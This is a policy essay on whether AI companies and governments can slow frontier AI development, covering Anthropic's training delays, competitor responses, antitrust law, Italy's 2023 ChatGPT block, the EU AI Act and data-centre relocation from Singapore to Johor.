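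Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, would have a larger effect if the company kept it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, because the wait repeats with each new model. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results can't confirm Lifland's, since they depend on the same simulation.

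Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a delay sets back the company that announces it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a sham this public. That is plausible, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence.

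Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after dipping below the initial offering price a week earlier. This counts a little against the fear that shareholders punish any restraint. But they may have agreed with Lifland that the delay was small, and one morning's trading is a poor guide to how they would react to a year-long halt.

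### Whether competitors slowed down too

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay the same day by proposing limits on superintelligence, but it did not announce a delay of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. No competitor seems to have postponed a training run in the first days after the announcement, though they had very little time to do so.

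In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused within a few weeks of each other. Each had its own accidents to deal with, and both were under pressure from an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI. The accidents and the letter explain the timing at least as well as one company responding to the other.

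OpenAI's September pause also didn't stop Anthropic from releasing a new model in October and two more in November. Anthropic had probably done much of the work on these models earlier, so the releases don't prove that it took advantage of the pause, but they make it hard to argue that it slowed down in response.

The American government didn't follow either. After meeting Xi in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead.

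Safety practices seem to spread more readily than delays. After their accidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both built systems that can stop a model when it behaves alarmingly, and both asked METR to review what had gone wrong. In September, Anthropic committed on its own to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei notes that AI companies then advocated similar steps across the industry in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

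Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the way good practices spread as companies compete for staff and customers. He has an interest in this account because it justifies building frontier AI to make it safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also drawing its competitors into a faster race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can influence others' safety practices from second place, though less strongly.

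The copied practices may achieve little without a law requiring them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that evaluators inside a laboratory would either depend on the industry for pay or hope to work in it. Bank supervisors, the example Amodei uses, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and the February decision somewhat supports that suspicion.

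Foreign rivals have even less reason to trust an American company's word. When Anthropic called in June for laboratories to slow or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. If Chinese researchers see such a call as marketing, they are unlikely to slow down.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

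If companies won't follow one another voluntarily, they could try to agree to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are usually hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty has a similar rule and specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development.

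In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. If AI companies agreed among themselves to delay better models, courts could reject their safety argument in the same way.

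Car makers provide an example closer to AI. In 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike that agreement, which made cars dirtier, an AI slowdown would aim to make products safer. European law can exempt agreements that benefit consumers, but AI companies would have to prove that theirs did and that it restricted competition no more than necessary.

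Companies can avoid most of this risk by asking for a law that binds them all. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for a law that would reduce competition. A statute could require the slowdown or exempt an agreement from competition law. This may be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and why the employees turned to the government in their letter.

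Without such a law, a company can still decide on its own to slow down. Competition law therefore makes it easiest for companies to hold back alone, which is when they are most exposed to free-riding.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Governments can restrain every company in their territory, but users can easily get around a ban on a product, as the Italian case shows. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, objecting to the use of that data for training and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way to object to the use of personal data.

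The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in Italy with those in other European countries over the same days to separate the effect of the block from anything that affected programmers everywhere. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

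Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed similar trends before the block. Relative to that mix, Italians used tools that hide a person's location more, which let them reach ChatGPT as if they were abroad. These tools may partly explain the quick recovery in output, though programmers could also have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

The 50% figure should be treated with caution because later results were more mixed. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early model behind ChatGPT may have misled beginners as often as it helped them. A ban on today's much better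 models would probably reduce productivity more.

No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, but European data regulators set up a joint task force on it within two weeks. OpenAI also offered its new objection form to users across the EU. So a single country won some changes beyond its borders, on matters that were easy for OpenAI to fix. The block didn't require OpenAI to stop developing anything, so it isn't evidence that one country could halt frontier training elsewhere.

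### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is a broader test because it covers a market of about 450 million people. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not limit how capable a model can be, so a developer that meets these duties can keep building stronger models.

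The rules apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so a developer that wants European customers can't avoid them by moving its laboratory to California or Dubai. It could instead refuse to sell in Europe, and some companies have held products back. In June 2024, Apple postponed several AI features in the EU, and the following month Meta said it would not release its models that handle both images and text there.

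Other laws mattered more in such delays than the AI Act, which opponents of regulation sometimes blame. Apple cited the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms, and Meta's main difficulty was whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' posts. Apple brought most of the features to Europe in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell frontier models there, so the market is evidently still worth the cost of complying.

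The Act has had some influence abroad, though it's hard to separate from a general interest in regulating AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, and the safety policies that California's SB 53 requires somewhat resemble those in the European code. The US federal government campaigned against heavy regulation, including in Europe. The requirements that spread were mostly to assess and disclose risks, a much lighter burden than a pause.

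Even these rules came under pressure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission presented the change as part of a drive to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, so fear of falling behind was not the only reason.

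The proposal left the main safety duties for frontier models in place, perhaps because few European companies build such models, whereas businesses all over Europe use AI for hiring and lending. If so, the EU, like Anthropic in February, softened its own rules where keeping them threatened to put it at a disadvantage.

### Data centres that crossed a border

Singapore is the clearest case of AI infrastructure moving. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, and it soon became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia.

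Singapore's pause wasn't the only cause. Johor also has cheaper land and power, and demand for AI took off soon after the pause ended. But developers needed a site close enough to Singapore to serve the same customers, and Johor would have been less attractive if Singapore had kept approving projects.

Singapore got what it wanted, since the new data centres used Malaysia's land and electricity. The same outcome would have been a failure for a government trying to slow AI. Some of the capacity in Johor later served Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips at home.
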